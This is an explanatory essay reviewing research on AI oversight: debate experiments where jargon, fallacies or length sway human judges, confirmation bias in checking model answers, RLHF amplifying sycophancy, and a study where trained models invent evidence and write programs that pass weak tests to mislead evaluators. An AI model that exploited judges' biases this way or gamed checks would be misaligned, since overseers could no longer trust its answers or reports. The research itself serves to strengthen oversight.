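Carro and colleagues didn't tell their debaters to exploit the judges' weaknesses, but a system trained to win might learn to. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four short detective stories with known culprits to study what happens when one side changes how it argues. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. The judges hadn't read the story.

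In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, a necklace disappears from a bed during a party. Marks in the carpet point to the culprit, Fiona Duncan, who wore shoes with pointed heels. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

Both sides set out facts from the story, then made their arguments, then replied to each other. Liu and colleagues altered the debates by rewriting one side's argument and reply. The rewritten side kept returning to the facts it had presented first (anchoring), used fallacies, used professional-sounding jargon, or argued at greater length. It accused the culprit in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each story had one original debate and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

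When the side that spoke first had been altered, 66.9% of people chose it. When its opponent had been altered, 49.7% did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for each alteration were:

| Alteration | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
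| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of these four estimates is statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of alteration. The estimates are similar, as we would expect if every alteration worked about equally well, but the intervals are wide enough that one or two alterations could account for most of the shift. So the experiment supports the claim that rewriting one side in these ways can sway people, but it doesn't show that jargon in particular does.

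The alterations didn't make people less accurate overall, because the altered side accused the culprit about half the time. People were right about 52% of the time in altered debates and 51% in the originals. The danger is that a system could use these methods to win whichever answer it defended.

### What the opponent couldn't say

Liu and colleagues tested the altered debates on six AI models before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it, and they had the rest rewritten. The 8.6 points therefore come from alterations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon might have less effect.

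This selection also makes the cause of the shift harder to identify. Rewriting an argument until it moves a judge may improve it in other ways, and the longer versions included an extra supporting reason, which can properly strengthen a case. A useful control would be to rewrite arguments in their original style and put them through the same selection. But training also favours whatever moves the judge, so the result is a reason to worry about debate even if we don't know exactly what moved people.

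A bigger limitation is that Liu and colleagues left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent couldn't respond to the alterations by pointing out a fallacy or asking what a piece of jargon meant. Debate is supposed to work because opponents do this. Both sides also had to stick to the facts of the story, so neither told the kind of lie that the pixel game is designed to expose. The experiment shows that people don't fully discount these methods without an opponent's help, which is weaker evidence against debate than the paper's title suggests.

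It is also unclear whether altering the first speaker's arguments helped. Of the 72 people who judged an original debate, 70.8% chose the first speaker, slightly more than when that speaker's arguments had been altered. The whole shift from the originals came from altering the second speaker's arguments. This pattern may be due to chance, because each comparison with the originals has a margin of error of about 13 points. The main result doesn't depend on these 72 people, because it compares altered debates with one another.

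Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story was run in only one order. The side accusing the real culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier to judge. Running each story in both orders would settle this. With only four stories, it is also hard to know how far the main result applies to other debates.

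Noticing an alteration might protect people against it. The 30% who correctly identified the more biased side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Nearly half of those who read an unaltered debate also reported bias.

Liu and colleagues told the AI systems which methods to use, so their results don't show that training would produce such methods. A 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, provides some evidence that it could. Debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge, even though training also made the judge more accurate on mathematical problems.

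### Checking a model that is usually right

The judges in the detective debates had no reason to trust one side more than the other. But someone checking an AI system's answer often knows which answer the system gave and expects it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe two biases that could affect such a person in *Confirmation bias*. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It is broader than belief bias, because it also affects what people look for and remember.

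In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and they knew that it was usually but not always right. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

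People's accuracy rose from 55% before they questioned the model to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, so they must have been wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right. The same habits would reduce accuracy more with a better model. People who corrected 38% of a model's wrong answers and rejected 18% of its right ones would score only about 80% with a model that was right 95% of the time.

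Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People who read both arguments generally moved less towards the model's answer, and they showed no clear sign of having become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Trusting the model less would by itself raise accuracy on the questions it got wrong, but should also lower accuracy on the ones it got right. The researchers didn't see that drop, so the arguments may have done more than make people wary.

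### When research raises confidence in a wrong answer

Perhaps people needed more time and independent sources. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

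The list didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Ten other people who did their research without AI help also scored 73%, though this group was too small for a reliable comparison. The two best people in that group scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

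It is reasonable to become more confident in an answer after finding support for it, but research should lower your average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose you are 75% confident in each of the model's answers, and your searches find support for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Finding support should raise your confidence to 86%, and finding none should lower it to 50%. Your confidence in the wrong answers will then average about 64%. More generally, if you correctly judge how strong your search results are as evidence, research can't on average make you more confident in wrong answers.

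Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the model's answer. For example, an answer about contract law might state three rules correctly and then misapply one of them. Someone who looks up the rules will find them all correct, but that doesn't show whether the model applied them properly.

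Alternatively, easily found web pages may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. People could then have become more confident in a wrong answer without favouring the model. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the model had picked the other answer. If people mostly confirm whatever the model chose, those participants' research should lead them towards that other answer.

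### A second look at an earlier success

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an AI model did better on both factual questions and reading comprehension than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

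Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. If people had instead succeeded by cross-examining the model, we might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. Suppose you know the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right both among those questions and among the rest. Answering the ones you know and accepting the model's answers to the others would give you 79%, without evaluating any arguments. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question you can.

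The message counts only weakly support this explanation, since hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. In reading comprehension, where talking to the model had also helped, the number of messages was not linked to accuracy. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), says only that the strategy likely contributed to the earlier results. It also cautions that the two new studies tested simple methods and provide little evidence about the prospects for overseeing AI in general.

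### Style and trust need different remedies

Liu and colleagues varied the form of the arguments, while Recchia and colleagues studied people who already had a reason to trust the arguer. It is sensible to start by trusting a model that is right 75% of the time, since its choice between two equally likely answers has a likelihood ratio of 3. It would be a mistake to let that trust also affect how one reads new evidence. Jargon that adds no information doesn't warrant even the initial trust, because either side can use it just as easily.

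Hiding a model's answer from judges could keep them from trusting it too much. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side matches the model's answer. The judges of the detective debates were close to this ideal, and the altered arguments still swayed them. An opponent who can respond to the alterations might reduce this effect. Hiding the answer also isn't always possible. For example, someone checking whether a model's claim to be safe is true already knows the model's answer.

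Both groups of researchers scored people mainly on their final answers, so a judge could get full credit for a right answer reached for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) could be used for a stricter test. It is a collection of solutions and arguments in which experts have marked or described the errors. Some of the arguments give the right verdict on whether a computer program works but the wrong explanation of its fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues used these to test whether AI models could find the flaw. Giving the same arguments to people would show how often they accept bad reasoning because the verdict is right.

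## Training and checking AI systems with judges who err systematically

When a judge gives an answer credit for irrelevant citations, the error can affect more than that answer, because developers also train AI systems on such judgments. Training makes the systems more likely to repeat whatever earned credit, including irrelevant citations.

### How a judge's mistake becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses preference data to build a reward model, which is a second AI model that scores answers. The developer then trains the original system to produce answers with high scores. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, applied here to single answers:

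P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Suppose people's choices imply that correctness is worth 1.0 and each citation 0.3, whether or not the citation supports anything (these weights are invented). A correct answer without citations scores 1.0 and a wrong answer with four citations scores 1.2, so people will choose the wrong answer 55% of the time. With three citations, the wrong answer would score 0.9, and people would choose the correct one slightly more often.

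Optimisation can greatly magnify even a 55% preference. One simple way to use a reward model is to draw several answers from the system and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a system gives the correct answer without citations 90% of the time and the wrong answer with four citations 10% of the time. If the developer keeps the best of 16 answers, the result will be wrong 81% of the time, because the wrong answer scores higher and is kept whenever it appears. Hiring more raters would only give a more precise estimate of how much raters value citations.

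A correct answer with four citations would score 2.2, higher than both, so this reward doesn't necessarily make a system less accurate. It does the most harm when the system can't find the correct answer, or when adding citations is much easier than finding it.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the same process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several answers, choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as their theory predicts.

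They suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake and prefer the answer that matches their own belief. The second explanation would be related to belief bias. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias toward agreement should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. That is still a conjecture, and since the experiment started with finished reward models, it doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the problem. A reward model that can't tell which answer is correct might also favour agreement.

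Counting votes isn't a reliable way to detect such a bias. Suppose a rater compares one endorsement with each of ten corrections, and chooses the endorsement 60% of the time against each of the first nine but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. The endorsement wins 54% of the comparisons overall. But the Bradley–Terry formula gives the outstanding correction such a high score that the corrections' average score is slightly above the endorsement's.

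Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that this penalty changes the trained system as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. Using it also requires a reliable way to detect endorsement, which is hard when an answer endorses a belief only by leaving things out.

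### Systems trained on human approval

The best-known experiment on this problem is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. These are the percentages of wrong answers that people accepted:

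| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41 | 65 |
| Reading, general reward model | 47 | 70 |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 30 | 48 |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely improved. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently than the earlier version, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

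Wen and colleagues modeled the programming reward on how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem with the reading results. The training code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. After the three researchers gave the full passages to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from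 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with the general reward model, and they didn't repeat the human judgments. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the missing text wasn't the only reason for the original result. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that training.

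The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. It is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can identify the right answer, as in the citation example when the correct answer is out of reach. Developers will face that situation again on questions too hard for everyone involved. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF systematically made models more indifferent to the truth, in tests that included two small Llama models.

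### Letting the critic overrule some human answers

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, suggested in May 2025 that a debate could allow for human errors even if no one knows where they are. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, he assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Their debate eventually reaches questions simple enough to put to a person.

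Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the person's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that survived whatever Bob chose.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's argument needs a "yes" to all 50 of its questions, Bob can defeat it by changing one answer. If it needs a "yes" to a majority of 301 questions, and people say "yes" to 280, Bob can reduce that to 180, which is still a majority. If people said "yes" to only 240, Bob could reduce that to 140, and Alice would lose.

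If people are wrong on at most 100 of the questions, Bob can correct all of their mistakes, so Alice can't win by exploiting them. But many true claims will also lose. A mathematical proof in which every step matters would fail if people had to judge the steps, even if they judged carefully. This may be acceptable when a wrong "yes" is much worse than a wrong "no", for example when the question is whether an AI system is safe to release.

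Bob can't write down his decision for every possible question. Irving therefore suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would overrule a particular answer, and resetting him each time keeps him from adjusting his decisions as the debate goes on. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions would show whether he stays within the limit. But Cliff would have to plan for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how well the scheme would work with debaters of limited ability.

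### Which questions count

A fraction of questions means little unless we specify which questions it covers and how much weight each one gets. They could be the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters actually put to them, which may be very different.

Suppose people err on 1% of ordinary questions, or 10,000 in a pool of a million. If a debate ends in 20 questions, a skilled debater may be able to draw all 20 from those 10,000, so that people who are usually right 99% of the time are wrong every time in the debate. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make debate safe.

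His rule has a problem under either way of counting. If the limit applies to the debaters' own questions, we have little reason to believe that people are wrong on only 1% of them. If it applies to ordinary questions, those about an unusual subject may make up less than 1% of the total, so Bob could overrule every answer in a debate on that subject, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, makes a similar objection. Suppose the debate is about whether a program will ever stop running, and the judge is an oracle that can answer this question for any program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers bear on the program being debated, so Bob can overrule them all, and Alice can win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle. Wei Dai asks whether Bob chooses which answers to overrule after seeing the main question. In the version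 with Cliff he does, since the debaters receive the question before anyone freezes the copy.

Wei Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replies that more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. If such a team rechecked 1,000 answers and changed 10, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8%. The method works only if researchers know which questions to sample, which Irving admits is hard. It also misses any mistake that the experts share with everyone else.

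Irving also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. He says this "isn't amazing" but expects that developers will have to set many safety limits this way. The resulting ε may be smaller than the rate at which people err. If people err on 5% of questions and progress stops once ε passes 2%, the method would set ε at just under 2% and leave more than half of the errors uncovered.

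Irving's reply doesn't address the computer program example. That seems the more serious objection, because even a perfectly measured ε wouldn't help if Bob could overrule every answer that matters.

### Arguments that don't depend on any one answer

Later work has counted errors only among the answers that an argument uses. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the human answers it uses never changes the result. They show that, for such a computation, people can check a single AI system's work without an opposing debater.

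In the simplest case, suppose an AI system would have to misreport more than 5% of people's answers to get a false result accepted. Rechecking 60 random answers would expose the misreporting at least 95% of the time. If one misreported answer in 10,000 were enough, a checker would have to recheck nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes but not with mistakes that people share.

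*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between Alice and Bob. Suppose people agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 papers meet this standard, but fewer than half of the 99 do, at least 17 of her 66 must be false. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one with a single random pick, and about a 94% chance with ten. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The debate rules let Bob instead point out that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case Alice loses.

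The saving grows when the debaters break each paper's claims into smaller claims, and then break those down again. If each claim splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 final claims to check. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false part at each level, he reaches a false final claim about once in 64 tries. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better without assuming something about how human judgments work.

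These methods are good at catching an AI system that misreports what people would say, but they offer less protection when people are wrong. Suppose 30 of Alice's 66 papers share a flawed statistical method that human judges can't recognise as flawed. Bob will pick some of those papers, the judges will approve them, and Alice will win with only 36 sound papers supporting her claim. The judges' one misunderstanding causes 30 errors, and her argument can withstand only 16.

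### Measuring what judges miss

Test sets with known errors can partly answer Wei Dai's question about measurement. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, includes solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law and programming. It scores judges on whether they can tell if a solution is correct, and separately on whether they find the error that an expert found. On flawed solutions, a judge who calls every solution flawed will do well on the first score but badly on the second.

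Such tests are expensive, and even experts struggle to produce reliable ones. Annotators marked only 222 of the 319 medical solutions as reliable. A good score also doesn't show how a judge will do against a debater who has learned to avoid the kinds of error in the test. Irving points out that developers can always see which questions their trained debaters ask. Researchers could have expert teams annotate a sample of those questions, repeating this as training changes the debaters' behaviour.

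Another approach is to measure whether an AI system is more persuasive when it is honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compare the probability a judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it with the probability the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that instead. Their measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the probabilities are 80% and 60%, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores 0, even if the system happens to be honest and the judge is therefore always right. This makes the measure more useful than accuracy for predicting what training will encourage.

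In a small trial with 100 school mathematics questions, debate rewarded honesty more than the other methods did. Letting the judge question a single adviser did worse than having the judge answer alone. But the judge was GPT-4o mini, an AI model from 2024, so human judges might respond differently.

### AI judges alongside people

An AI system can also help people find mistakes. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by an AI model. Models used this way also report flaws that don't exist, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, so people have to check the criticisms too.

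Adding an AI judge's vote to a person's helps little if the same answers mislead both. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), combining several AI judges reduces the biases peculiar to each but not those they share. Discarding answers the judges disagree on can also backfire, since one judge may have detected a real danger that the others missed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends making an AI judge commit to its own answer before it considers the one it is grading.

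AI judges can also be too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well they could tell whether another AI system had completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied far more on the system's account of its work than on screenshots of the result, so a failed attempt that ended with a claim of success often passed.

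### Correcting for a judge's bias

Signal detection theory, which researchers used to study belief bias, suggests that a stricter threshold for accepting answers can partly remedy a judge's leniency. Suppose an AI system is right 20% of the time, and its judge accepts and rewards 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Only 57% of the rewarded answers will be right. If the judge raises the threshold by one standard deviation without getting any better at telling right from wrong, it will accept 50% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and 85% of the rewarded answers will be right.

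The stricter judge rejects many more good answers, but it may still be the better choice. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that systematic wrong rejections tend to slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a system can exploit may stall its progress or make its performance collapse.

Requiring a higher score doesn't correct for a judge's preference for citations, because a wrong answer can reach that score by adding more of them. Researchers would have to estimate how much citations affect the judge's score, for example by showing the same answers with and without irrelevant citations, and subtract that amount. With the invented weights, subtracting 0.3 per citation would put the wrong answer back below the correct one.

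This works only for biases that someone has thought to measure. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, argues that a realistic model of human error would also have to include tiredness, time pressure, skill, task difficulty and attempts at manipulation. Some of these mostly add random mistakes, but manipulation can push people's errors in one direction. A correction estimated from ordinary answers could therefore be wrong for a system that has learned to influence its judges, and researchers would need to estimate it again from that system's own answers.
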